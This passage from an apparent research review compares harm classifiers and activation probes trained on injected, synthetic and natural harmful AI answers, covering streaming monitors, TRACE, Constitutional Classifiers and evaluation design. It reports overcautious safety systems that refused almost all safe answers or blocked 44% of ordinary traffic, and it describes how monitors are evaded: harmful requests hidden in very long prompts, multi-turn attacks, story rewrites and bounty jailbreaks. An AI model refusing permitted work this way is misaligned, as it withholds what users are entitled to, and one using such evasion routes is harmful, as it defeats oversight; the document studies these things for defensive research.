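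The weights α and β set the importance of each part. The consistency loss is

−log(1 − w + w × t)

where *w* is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful and *t* is the highest score of any token. Suppose *w* is 0.9. If no token scores above 0.1, the loss is 1.66, but if one token scores 0.9, the loss is only 0.09. The monitor therefore learns to find at least one harmful token in every answer that it considers harmful. This suits an answer that contains dangerous instructions. In the fake review, no token deserves a high score, so the monitor would have to pick some harmless word to blame.

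In use, the monitor uses only the token scores and stops the answer once a set number of tokens (four in the main tests) have scored above a threshold. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 97.5%, averaged over harmful and harmless answers. A model of the same size trained only on complete answers scored 92.8% on complete answers, but 78.6% when judging them as they were being written. On average, the monitor detected harm after the first 18% of an answer.

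The model that scored 78.6% was probably classifying answers by their prompts, since an answer's opening words give it little other information. Based on the counts in FineHarm, a rule that flags every answer to a harmful prompt and passes every other answer would score 78.3%, and its precision and recall for each class would be within one percentage point of the model's. Lenin and colleagues found that their guard also classified answers by their prompts.

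The monitor clearly does better than that rule, so it can distinguish many safe answers to harmful prompts from harmful ones. But half of its detections came within the first 10% of the answer, so it may often be detecting that the model has begun to comply with a harmful request, before anything harmful has appeared. Detecting compliance is useful for stopping dangerous instructions but would not help with the slanted leadership answer, which responds to an innocent question. The test set would contain only about 16 harmful replies to benign prompts.

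*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a monitor to predict how risky the rest of an unfinished answer is likely to be, without deciding which tokens are harmful. The training labels come from having a model continue the answer several times and scoring the results with another classifier. This approach suits harm that builds up gradually, but the labels miss any harm that the scoring classifier misses.

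Some newer tests of streaming monitors use splicing again. The benchmark in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) includes answers in which background information or a disclaimer precedes an unsafe response. Such a test can show whether a monitor raises no alarm during the safe part and flags the harm soon after it begins, but it cannot include answers where the harm has no clear starting point.

### How far harm extends through an answer

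Evidence from a model's internal activations also suggests that harm is often spread out. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that edits a model's activations, rather than its text, as the model writes. The system first learns 800 recurring activation patterns, called concepts. A concept counts as harmful if it appears in harmful answers more often than the overall rate of harmful answers would predict. Whenever the latest token matches a harmful concept, the system shifts that token's activation away from the concept and towards a similar benign one, which changes the words that follow.

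In a test on Qwen3-8B, the model wrote all the original answers itself, in response to prompts from the safety benchmark WildGuard, so the harm was natural. The system edited about 63% of tokens in the harmful answers and about 11% in the safe ones. In the harmful answers, the share was nearly the same in every quarter of the answer.

The 63% figure does not measure how many words were harmful, because the system's training encourages harmful and safe answers to use different concepts, which spreads the "harmful" label across ordinary words in harmful answers. The figure also depends on the strength of the edits. On a separate sample of harmful cases, the system edited 87% of tokens with the weakest edits and 63% with the strongest, probably because strong edits steer the answer away from harmful concepts sooner.

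A separate check by Garg and colleagues gives a much lower figure. They had Google's Gemini describe the concepts and label them harmful, benign or neutral. In the part of harmful answers before the system detected them, only 6% of the sequence of concepts was labelled harmful. For 76%, Gemini's descriptions did not agree well enough to give the concept a name. So most of the edits cannot be matched to recognisable harmful content.

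These percentages and those from FineHarm measure different things, but none of them is consistent with harm being one bad passage in a good answer. A rewriter that removed harm span by span would have to remove much of a typical harmful answer, and it could still leave sentences that serve the harmful purpose. Injected pairs don't train a rewriter to make such large cuts or to recognize such sentences.

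### The same answer for different people

Context matters even for deciding whether a user's message is toxic. *ToxicChat* provided early evidence of this in 2023. Its labels apply to users' messages to a chatbot, not to the chatbot's answers. The paper trained RoBERTa classifiers on six older datasets and tested them on these real messages, in which all the harm was natural. F1 ranged from 0 for the classifier trained on film reviews to 0.52 for the one trained on abusive conversations with earlier chatbots. A classifier trained on other ToxicChat messages reached 0.72.

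One reason for the gap is that people talk to chatbots differently from how they post online. They ask questions and give instructions, and some wrap a harmful request in harmless text to trick the chatbot. A classifier trained on all six older datasets detected 5% of these tricks, compared with 84% for the one trained on ToxicChat. A developer who injects insults from social media may therefore have to deal with a shift in setting as well as the shift caused by injection. However, ToxicChat covers only the first message of each conversation, so it does not test harm that depends on earlier messages.

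More recent work tests whether the same answer is safe for different users. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates models' advice from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), with and without information about the user. In two of its cases, the advice scored 5 for a generic user but only 2 or 3 once the evaluator knew the user's circumstances. As with the negotiation advice, no classifier that reads only the answer could be right both times, because the wording was identical.

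Real conversations raise the same problem. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines answers that ChatGPT gave to users in four countries of the Global South. It builds a profile of each user from their earlier conversations and has a language model judge whether the advice is safe for that person. Both the harm and the context are natural. The method requires a long history of private conversations, which few developers of safety models have, and a judge that understands the medical risk.

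What counts as harmful can also depend on the rules of the organisation that runs the chatbot. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested whether 10 leading general-purpose models and 5 guards that accept custom policies could apply a written policy to conversations constructed with the help of language models. It found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or when the policy defined a new concept. A classifier trained on injected harm learns the developer's policy from its training labels, so it would need new data whenever the policy changed.

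A classifier needs to read the conversation to judge an answer, but it can then rely too much on the prompt. *SingGuard* (2026) points out that an answer that seems neutral can be unsafe if it supplies useful details for a harmful request. But *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that the best guard it tested was more likely to flag an answer if the prompt was harmful, whatever the answer contained. The same guard was weak at detecting harmful answers to safe prompts.

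A developer could adapt injection to this problem by inserting the context instead of the harm. The peanut recipe would stay unchanged, and one version of the conversation would include a message saying that the user has a peanut allergy. The answer would contain no trace of insertion because nobody had edited it. The training data would also need conversations in which the user mentions an allergy and receives a suitable recipe, or the classifier would learn to treat every mention of an allergy as a sign of harm. No experiment described here has tested this approach.

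### When a local edit cannot help

Using a rewriter assumes that part of a harmful answer is worth keeping once the harm is removed. This is true of one FineHarm example, in which a user asks a chatbot to sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into someone's email and suggest a healthy breakfast. Removing the email instructions leaves three complete and useful answers.

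Another example in the dataset is a video script that promotes hatred of a religious group. It includes lines such as "The time for change is now", which would be harmless in an appeal for a food bank. Local edits can't fix the script because its purpose is to promote hatred. If a rewriter deleted the openly hateful sentences, the remaining lines would still call on viewers to join a campaign against the group, or would no longer make sense.

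The slanted leadership answer is different because the question behind it is legitimate. A complete replacement could serve the user better than the original, provided the model does not slant it again. For the hateful script, the model can refuse or offer something else, such as a factual account of the group's beliefs. Both options deliberately withhold what the user asked for.

The main drawback of a safety system is that it loses useful content when it replaces or refuses too much. Garg and colleagues compared several ways of making Qwen3-8B safer on the WildGuard prompts. The table shows how often the model still gave a harmful answer where its original answer had been harmful, and how often it refused where its original answer had been safe.

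| Method | Harmful answers remaining | Refusals where the original answer was safe |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87% | 25% |
| Reminder to answer responsibly | 29% | 33% |
| Refusal signal added to every answer | 0% | 97% |
| Refusal signal added only for some prompts | 28% | 49% |
| TRACE | 31% | 25% |

Some refusals are appropriate even in the right-hand column, because refusing a harmful request counts as a safe answer. Adding a refusal signal to every answer eliminated the harm only by making the model refuse almost everything. TRACE hardly changed the refusal rate but left nearly a third of the harmful cases harmful.

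TRACE also made the text worse. For the harmful cases in a validation sample, the researchers measured the share of three-word sequences that were unique, counting garbled or very short answers as zero. The average was 0.82 with the weakest edits, which left 79% of the answers harmful, and 0.51 with the stronger edits used in the table. A repetitive answer may be harmless only because it is no longer useful, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent gain in safety may come from degraded text.

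The refusal rate does not measure this kind of loss, and neither does a check only for whether the new answer is safe, like the one that accepted nearly all of *PolicyMem*'s rewrites. When an answer is harmful throughout, a fair test would compare its replacement with a good answer to any legitimate part of the request, instead of measuring how much of the original text remains.

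## Classifiers and probes trained on fully synthetic examples

Injected harm is often synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote it on request, but either property can occur without the other. OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs into code by hand, so those bugs were injected but not synthetic. In a fully synthetic answer, a model writes the whole text, so nothing is injected. Experiments with these answers test whether artificial training data transfers without injection.

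Probes and classifiers trained mostly or entirely on synthetic text often transfer to the harm that language models produce. They have worked well on real conversations, and some have withstood thousands of hours of attempts to get past them. But the best results are for subjects or requests that are fairly easy to recognise as dangerous, and the score was much lower on the test that comes closest to natural harmful answers.

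Fully synthetic text has no trace of insertion, and the harm in it can run through the whole answer. But it is usually off-policy, like injected data, and the developer still decides how common the harm is.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on fully synthetic text and tested them mostly on real text. The probes were trained to detect high-stakes conversations rather than harmful ones. A conversation is high-stakes if a model's output could have serious consequences, as medical or investment advice can, even when the advice is good.

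To produce the training data, GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations in the same field and with the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another class loses interest in its compost project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages as similar as it could. Finally, it rated the stakes of each message and its own confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages with middling stakes ratings or low confidence ratings. About 8,000 messages remained.

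The researchers had first asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, but the messages relied too much on particular words. To find these words, they trained a classifier that only counts words and looked at which ones influenced it most. "Crisis" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, while "minor" and "delightful" pointed to low stakes. They then removed the messages dominated by such words.

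This reduced the probe's reliance on the shortcut but didn't eliminate it. The finished probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". But a word-counting classifier trained on the same data did far worse than the probe on the outside tests, so the probe had learned more than a list of words.

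Five of these six tests used text that McKenzie and colleagues classed as natural: chatbot conversations, medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social-media posts about mental health, and prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. The sixth, ToolACE, contains synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools. Nobody inserted high-stakes passages into any of the six.

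A probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and having a larger model check the texts they flag.

Still, this transfer is much better than Wang and colleagues found with their probes, which learned surface patterns from harmful and harmless requests with different sources. The high-stakes data was more artificial, but its two classes were better matched, so artificial text seems to be a smaller obstacle than mismatched classes. The comparison is loose because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold.

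Continuing to train the probe on real examples from the same sources as the tests improved it further. As few as 32 examples raised its AUROC noticeably, and with more, it outperformed the best prompted language model. Synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples, and training on synthetic data before real data worked slightly better than mixing the two. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in bug detection, where a few hundred real bugs corrected a detector already trained on inserted ones.

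The harmless part of a prompt could also lower the probe's score, as when a prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people. Each training message came from a single situation, either high-stakes or low-stakes, so the probe was trained on few messages that were mostly harmless but had a small dangerous part. Injected data might help to fix this weakness.

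### How much synthetic data a probe needs

A later study included a target closer to natural harm. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that follow the user's instruction, and replies that could harm a person physically, psychologically or financially. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the main probes read the activations of Gemma 3 27B.

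The probe for harmful replies needed little training data. When the generating models had a description of the kinds of conversation in the tests, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the probe's mean AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.06, depending on which model wrote the data. The same cut lowered the instruction probe's mean AUROC by 0.08 to 0.21.

Checkervarty explains the difference by *coverage*, or how much training examples of one kind of conversation help a probe with other kinds. The study measured how many examples a probe needed to reach half of its eventual improvement. When all the examples were of the same kind as the test, the median was about 7 for harmful replies and 11 for instructions, so neither was much harder to learn than the other. With a mixture of kinds, the median was 18 for harmful replies and 117 for instructions. Examples of one kind of harmful reply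 helped the probe with other kinds, but examples of one way of ignoring an instruction helped much less with other ways.

A developer can estimate this effect from generated data alone:

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The formula predicts R, how many times more examples a probe needs from a mixed set than from a set of the right kind. It uses K, the number of kinds, and T, the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. R is 1 if the kinds are interchangeable (T = 1), and R equals K if a probe trained on one kind does no better than chance on the others (T = 0.5). For harmful replies, K was 4 and T was 0.86, so the formula predicts an R of about 1.8, close to the measured median of 2.1. For single test sets, it was often wrong by more than a factor of two.

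T was lower on real examples, at 0.75 for harmful replies. A developer who measured coverage only on generated text would therefore somewhat overestimate transfer between kinds on real text.

A probe can also need few examples and still work poorly, because it may stop improving at a low score. The table shows AUROC on the four tests of harmful replies, averaged over the four generating models.

| Test set | Source of the replies | 80 examples | 590 examples |
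|---|---|---|---|
| Daily dilemmas | Constructed, one reply recommending each of two actions | 0.946 | 0.971 |
| AI dilemmas | Constructed in the same way | 0.863 | 0.930 |
| Refusal | Harmful choices and replies to attacks, each paired with a standard refusal | 0.924 | 0.929 |
| Ant-HH | Mainly a chatbot's own replies in conversations with people | 0.717 | 0.736 |

Ant-HH is the closest of the four test sets to a test of natural harm, although people deliberately provoked many of its harmful replies. The probe did far worse on it than on the others, and more synthetic data barely helped. Even examples written to resemble Ant-HH worked less well than examples written for a different test set.

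The test may account for some of the gap. Ant-HH has only 134 conversations, and a language model audited their labels and rejected about a sixth, mostly because the label fitted the user's request instead of the reply. Better instructions to the generating model also raised the score to around 0.9. But Claude Opus 5 wrote those instructions after reading the test conversations, which a developer without natural examples could not do.

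Probes trained on real examples from the same source as Ant-HH were on track to reach an AUROC of 0.99 or more. The synthetic examples may have lacked something important. But the harmful and harmless conversations in Ant-HH come from different collections and answer different prompts, so a probe trained on real examples could also score well by telling the collections apart. The two dilemma sets rule out this shortcut because each prompt has both a harmful and a harmless reply.

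All of these probes depended on more than synthetic data. Checkervarty decided when to stop training by using real or constructed examples from the same sources as the tests, including 290 for harmful replies. A developer without such examples might do worse.

The result on daily dilemmas is the most encouraging for detecting the slanted leadership answer, because the harm in the dilemmas comes from the recommended action, not from offensive words. But each dilemma offers two clear options, and the harmful reply openly recommends the worse one, whereas the leadership answer never openly recommends a worse option.

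### Examples generated from written rules

Developers can also start from rules that define what is allowed and forbidden. The rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They permit explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones because they give the classifier harmless examples on nearby subjects.

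The developers have a model write requests and answers in each category, then vary this text by translating it, paraphrasing it, changing the accompanying instructions and applying known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks. The developers then add a large pool of ordinary harmless text. The classifiers caught more attacks at the same false positive rate when trained on more data or on more types of variation.

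To test an early version, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method of getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task and submitted 113 reports. No reported method produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, although some produced answers to several. The guarded model wrote the answers, so any harm in them was natural, although heavily provoked.

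The early version achieved this partly by blocking far too much, including about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of a set of attack attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. However, the developers assembled those attempts in advance, so this test did not measure performance against human attackers, who adapt to what they see.

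Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses the same kind of synthetic data but judges each answer together with the conversation before it, because attackers had obtained answers that looked harmless on their own. To save money, the system checks all traffic with a probe and sends only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

The way they trained the probe is relevant to injection. An injected example records where the harm starts, but a fully synthetic example usually has only one label for the whole conversation. Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. In ordinary training, the opening appears equally often under both labels, so the probe learns to give it a probability of harm of 0.5. The developers avoided this by weighting the loss at each token *t*:

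wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zₛ / τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions *s*, and τ is 1. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening as harmless, as long as its score rises once the harm appears. So a developer can train a probe to locate harm without knowing its exact position, which removes one of the advantages of injection.

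The developers tested this probe on about 7,000 real attempts to extract dangerous information. In the best configuration, about 1.4% of attempts both produced a harmful answer and went undetected by the probe. The training data apparently included some exchanges from other human attackers, so the probe may not have learned from synthetic text alone.

People then spent about 1,700 hours attacking the complete system. One attack got it to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but no attack got it to answer all eight. Experts had found a method that worked against an intermediate version, using substantial effort and automated tools. In a month of real traffic, the complete system flagged 0.05% of requests.

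These are strong results for synthetic data. Attackers search for gaps in a classifier's training and keep whatever works, so resisting them is harder than catching the same kind of harm in ordinary use. But the attackers all wanted specific dangerous information, and the rules described that information in advance. Nobody tested whether the method catches harm that a model writes in reply to an innocent question. The low flag rate does not show this either, because nobody knows how many harmful answers that month of traffic contained.

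A developer could easily write a rule against sexist career advice. Getting a model to write examples as subtle as the slanted leadership answer would be harder. A bounty for attackers would not reveal a failure, because the woman asking for advice is not trying to get past a safeguard.

### Matched pairs and varied sources

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents, which can use tools and run code as well as write text. It looks for threats such as attempts to hijack an agent and answers that leak passwords. For each of 185 narrow risks, 74 language models wrote pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless, that share surface features. For instance, an answer that leaks a password might be paired with one that explains how to store passwords safely.

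The pairs serve the same purpose as those in HaloGuard's training data. The same model writes both halves of each pair, which also avoids the problem Lenin and colleagues had when different models wrote the safe and harmful answers. But the team did not train a guard without the pairs, so it is unclear how much the pairs contributed.

The largest version had an F1 of 97% on the team's own test prompts and 98% on its test answers. Language models wrote both test sets, and seven models voted on the labels. On prompts adapted from five public benchmarks, F1 fell to 91%. Recall hardly changed, but the published figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 4% to 33%. The benchmark prompts were evidently difficult, since every other guard with a recall above 90% wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The benchmark set contained no answers, so the team tested how well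 its guard judged answers only on synthetic text made in much the same way as the training data.

Matched pairs cannot prepare a classifier for formats missing from its training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Experts selected the short attacks and the harmless security questions in the training data, models wrote the longer conversations, and most of the ordinary examples were real traffic. The probes classified users' prompts, not Gemini's answers.

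One test reversed the usual direction of transfer, with injected harm in the test prompts but not in the training data. The researchers placed harmful requests at the start, near the end or at the end of very long prompts full of harmless code. A common type of probe trained only on shorter prompts missed 88% of these requests, and a probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99%.

The averaging probe failed because long prompts diluted the signal. If a request takes up 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000, raising the score of each of those tokens by 10 points raises the average by only about 0.001. A probe could use the highest token score instead, but a long prompt then creates many chances for a false alarm. One such probe missed none of the hidden requests but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The researchers selected a design that averages scores over stretches of ten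 tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the hidden requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

Training the common type of probe on long prompts also reduced its misses, from 88% to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much. Neither remedy solved every problem. The selected probe missed 9% of short attacks, 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42% of attacks that a model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and training data from diverse sources. Checkervarty's results suggest that diversity matters most when training on one kind of example does little to help a probe detect the others.

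### How real the test sets are

Language models wrote or labelled much of the test data behind all this evidence, which could make synthetic training data look better than it is. GPT-4o wrote the high-stakes training messages and labelled all six test sets. If it mislabelled some situations, a probe that learned the same mistakes would be scored as correct for repeating them. McKenzie and colleagues also removed test items that GPT-4o rated ambiguous, so the tests contained fewer hard cases than real traffic would.

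The researchers checked the labels by hand on about 20 items from each test set. They agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time. This suggests that the labels were reasonable, although the sample was small and the same researchers had designed the study.

Checkervarty's high-stakes probes also weaken the objection. They were trained on text written by four other models and still reached a mean AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on four of the same test sets. The good transfer therefore did not depend on GPT-4o writing the training data, though text from different models may reflect some of the same views. Model-written tests are also not necessarily easy. ToolACE, the only model-written set of the four, was the hardest, with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 on the others.

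For harmful replies, the pattern was the opposite, with high scores on the constructed dilemmas and a low score on the chatbot's own replies. This may be because stakes depend mostly on the subject, which is visible no matter who wrote the text, while harm depends on what the reply says about the subject. A model asked for a harmful reply may not write one that resembles the harm in real conversations.

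Selecting examples by model agreement is a more serious problem for subtle harm. Checkervarty kept a pair of replies only if two passes by a language model agreed on the labels, and *SingGuard-NSFA* discarded any test item on which its seven models reached no majority. Such filters would probably remove the slanted leadership answer or keep it with a harmless label.

The attacks on Anthropic's classifiers avoid much of this difficulty because people designed the attacks and the guarded model wrote the answers. Language models still graded the answers, comparing each one with a list of technical details that a harmful answer would contain. That works for the steps of a dangerous procedure, but nobody could write such a list for advice that is harmful because of its overall slant.

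## How to measure the gap and reduce it

To measure how much worse a classifier performs when trained on injected harm, a developer would train two classifiers that differ only in whether their harmful examples were injected or natural, then test both on both kinds of harm. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with harmful answers from language models. The experiment would be feasible now for blatant harm, since Mishra and colleagues alone collected more than 1,500 natural harmful answers.

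### The four-way test

Both classifiers start from the same model and train on the same number of harmful and harmless answers. The developer sets each threshold so that the classifier flags 2% of harmless natural answers, then measures recall. Suppose the results are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Injected harm caught | Natural harm caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on injected harm | 90% | 40% |
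| Trained on natural harm | 75% | 80% |

A classifier trained on natural harm catches 80% of it (second row), while one trained on injected harm catches 40% (first row), so training on injected harm lowers detection of natural harm by 40 percentage points. The fall from 90% to 40% in the first row doesn't measure this loss, because natural harm may be harder to detect than injected harm. If the classifier trained on natural harm had caught only 45%, injected data would be nearly as good as natural data, and the developer would need a better model or more examples of either kind. The 75% suggests that the injected set contains some harm that the natural set lacks, which would be a reason to combine them.

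The developer should also measure each classifier's recall at a threshold chosen without looking at any natural answers. If recall on natural harm is poor only at that threshold, a small set of natural answers would be enough to reset the threshold.

### Controls

The injected and natural sets should cover the same categories of harm in the same proportions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows how much categories can matter, although it studies training models to refuse, not training classifiers. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 38.6% of the test prompts. After standard preference tuning, models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the prompts in these categories, compared with 16.5% in the more common ones. Someone comparing injected and natural sets with such different mixtures could easily mistake an effect of category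 for an effect of injection.

The two sets should also match in length, prompts and the model that wrote the benign text. The same people should label both sets without relying on the injection record, because some insertions turn out harmless. However, if the developer matches the sets too closely, for example by keeping only natural answers with one bad sentence, the test will no longer include the harm that injection represents least well.

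A third test set would contain harmless insertions. The program that adds a sexist remark to the leadership answer would instead add a harmless sentence, such as a tip about booking meeting rooms. A classifier that flags these answers much more often than the untouched originals is reacting to the insertion itself.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also checks how similar its two sets are by training a classifier to tell them apart, as Ben-David and colleagues did. It uses the score for two halves of the same set as a baseline. If a developer did this with injected and natural harm, a high score would suggest that transfer might fail but wouldn't prove it. In the image experiments in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a classifier could separate real from synthetic images almost perfectly, yet the error on real images usually rose and fell with the error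 on synthetic ones.

Explicit, implicit and whole-text harm need separate scores, as *HalluGen* (2025), a study of image restoration, illustrates. Its detector was trained on synthetic faults and had an AUROC of 0.91 on synthetic faults that contradict the original measurement, 0.77 on synthetic faults that are consistent with it, and 0.73 on the real faults of restoration models. Transfer to real faults looks poor compared with the first score but good compared with the second, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to artificial training data without knowing how many of the real faults are of each kind.

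If the classifier also marks where the harm is, exact-match scoring is a poor way to compare its performance on injected and natural harm. An injected span has a known start and end, but people disagree about the boundaries of natural harm. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) examined passages in which several annotators had marked a language model's factual errors, and scored each annotator against the majority of the others. F1 was 0.288 when spans had to match exactly and 0.653 when overlapping characters counted. A classifier that marked natural harm as well as a person does could therefore get a very low exact-match score.

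### Partial versions of the test

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the top row of the four-way test in *HalluPeer* on a different kind of fault, false statements about a paper in a peer review. They used a language model to insert such statements into reviews for one conference and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect them. On reviews for another conference, the Qwen model caught 85% of those with errors inserted in the same way. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 13% of the clean ones.

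For the natural test, two experts read 1,161 unaltered reviews from that second conference and found errors in 20. The detector flagged all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the others, so only 7% of the 272 flagged reviews contained an error. Detecting all 20 is good evidence that training on injected errors can transfer, but with so few cases, the result is compatible with a true recall as low as about 83%.

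The extra false alarms may come from differences between the reviews rather than from insertion traces. Lin and colleagues inserted errors only into reviews that agreed with the summary of all the paper's reviews, so the clean reviews in the injected test were probably more reliable than average. Real reviews also repeat exaggerated claims from the papers, which the detector sometimes mistook for the reviewer's own errors. A second injected test would not have revealed the problem, because F1 changed by at most two percentage points when other language models inserted the errors.

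Lin and colleagues also tested models without the extra training. The same Qwen model caught 19 of the 20 errors but also flagged 29.5% of the other reviews, so the training mainly reduced false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 and flagged only 0.3% of the others. On this task, a more capable model without the training was much more precise than a smaller one trained on injected errors.

The study has no detector trained on natural errors, so it can't show how much performance was lost by training on injected ones. Pletenev and colleagues trained rewriters on both injected and natural toxicity but tested them only on natural toxicity, so their results fill only the right-hand column. *OptArgus* (2026), which looks for errors in mathematical models written by language models, has a good design for the test sets. Its clean, injected and natural test sets all start from the same 484 verified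 problems, and experts labelled the natural errors. A developer could do the same for harm by sending one set of prompts to a model, labelling the model's answers, and injecting harm into the good ones.

### What rare harm does to precision

Even a classifier that transfers perfectly will raise mostly false alarms if harm is rare enough. The table shows what would happen with a million answers if a classifier flagged 2% of the harmless ones.

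| Share of answers that are harmful | Recall | Harmful answers caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 90% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 97.8% |
| Half | 40% | 200,000 | 10,000 | 95.2% |
| One in a thousand | 90% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| One in a thousand | 40% | 400 | 19,980 | 2.0% |

The fall from 97.8% to 4.3% is due entirely to prevalence, since the classifier has not changed. The further fall to 2.0% is due to transfer. A short formula separates the two:

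odds that a flag is correct = odds that an answer is harmful × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

The odds that a flagged output is harmful equal the odds of harm before flagging, here 1 to 999, multiplied by the classifier's likelihood ratio. Poor transfer lowers that ratio from 45 to 20, so the odds are 20 to 999 instead of 45 to 999.

Precision is a poor measure for detecting a transfer problem. On the balanced test, it falls by less than three percentage points while the number of missed answers rises sixfold. Transfer can also affect the false positive rate, as it may have in the peer-review study, so a developer should separately report recall and the false positive rate on natural text.

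Some kinds of harmful content are rarer than one in a thousand. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful answers can flag at most 0.09% of harmless ones if half of its flags are to be correct. Better training data alone may not bring the false positive rate that low, so a system would probably need a second, more careful check of whatever the classifier flags.

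### When the judge has the same blind spots

Developers often use a language model to label which natural answers are harmful. As with the high-stakes probes, if this judge makes the same mistakes as the classifier, the classifier will look better than it is.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful answers, 450 of them blatant and 550 slanted like the second leadership answer. The judge labels only the blatant ones harmful, and the classifier catches 400 of those and none of the slanted ones. Measured recall is 89%, but true recall is 40%. A better classifier that also caught the slanted answers would score worse, because the test would count them as false alarms.

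Human labels help only if people also read answers that the classifier did not flag. Lin and colleagues had experts inspect 200 flagged cases, and the experts confirmed 11 errors. This check gives an idea of precision but can't reveal missed errors. In the main natural test, the experts read all the reviews without seeing the detector's output, so they could find errors that it had missed.

When harm is rare, this requires people to read many answers. In the last row of the table, the classifier leaves 979,620 answers unflagged, and 600 of them are harmful, about one in 1,600. Suppose people read 3,000 random unflagged answers and find no harm. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. That would mean about 980 harmful answers missed and 400 caught, so recall could be as low as 29%.

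A developer can find more misses with the same effort by reading a larger share of the answers where misses are likely, such as career advice or answers that a different judge flags. The developer then has to weight each harmful answer by how thinly its group was sampled, so if people read one in ten answers from a group, each harmful one they find counts as ten. Some of the sample must still be random, or nobody will notice harm in unexpected places.

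Human labellers may also miss the slant in the leadership answer if they see it on its own. Showing them two answers to the same question, one given to a man and one to a woman, would make the difference visible.

### What matched rewriting can show

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, the 2026 study that reworded 4chan posts, offers some reassurance about artificial data. The researchers asked nine models to perform nine harmless tasks, such as translating or summarising, on 184 real posts and their reworded versions. On average, Qwen3 responded harmfully to 4.91 of the nine tasks with the real posts and 4.97 with the reworded ones. No model's average differed by more than about 0.1 between the two versions, and none of the differences were significant.

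But the reworded posts kept their original content. A test on independent harm is more demanding, because the artificial text must also resemble real harm in content. That harder test is the relevant one for injected harm and for the study's main dataset, which an uncensored model wrote from scratch. The comparison with reworded posts therefore doesn't directly validate that dataset.

The selection of posts also made the pairs more alike. The researchers used OpenAI's Moderation API to choose the original posts and dropped the 16 reworded posts that it no longer flagged, so the comparison excluded any harmful post that the API did not flag. They also used the API to judge the models' responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 81% of a sample.

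### Collecting real failures

The most direct remedy for unrealistic examples of harm is to find more real ones. Random sampling wastes most of the labelling effort, so developers use *active learning*, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. Markov and colleagues used it for an early version of OpenAI's moderation system. That system is outdated, but the study is still useful because it measured the value of synthetic and real data on OpenAI's own traffic.

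In each round of one experiment, a classifier scored 500,000 texts, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. Some were random, some had high scores, and some had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the chosen texts were harmful, compared with 3.4% of a random sample, and the share of hateful threats was 22 times as high (0.67% compared with 0.03%). After three rounds, the classifier had improved more in every category than one trained on random samples.

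Markov and colleagues also compared three training sets. The first had about 90,000 texts from public sources. The second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the third also added 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic. The table gives AUPRC on other texts from that traffic, in which nobody had inserted harm.

| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With synthetic and real traffic |
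|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
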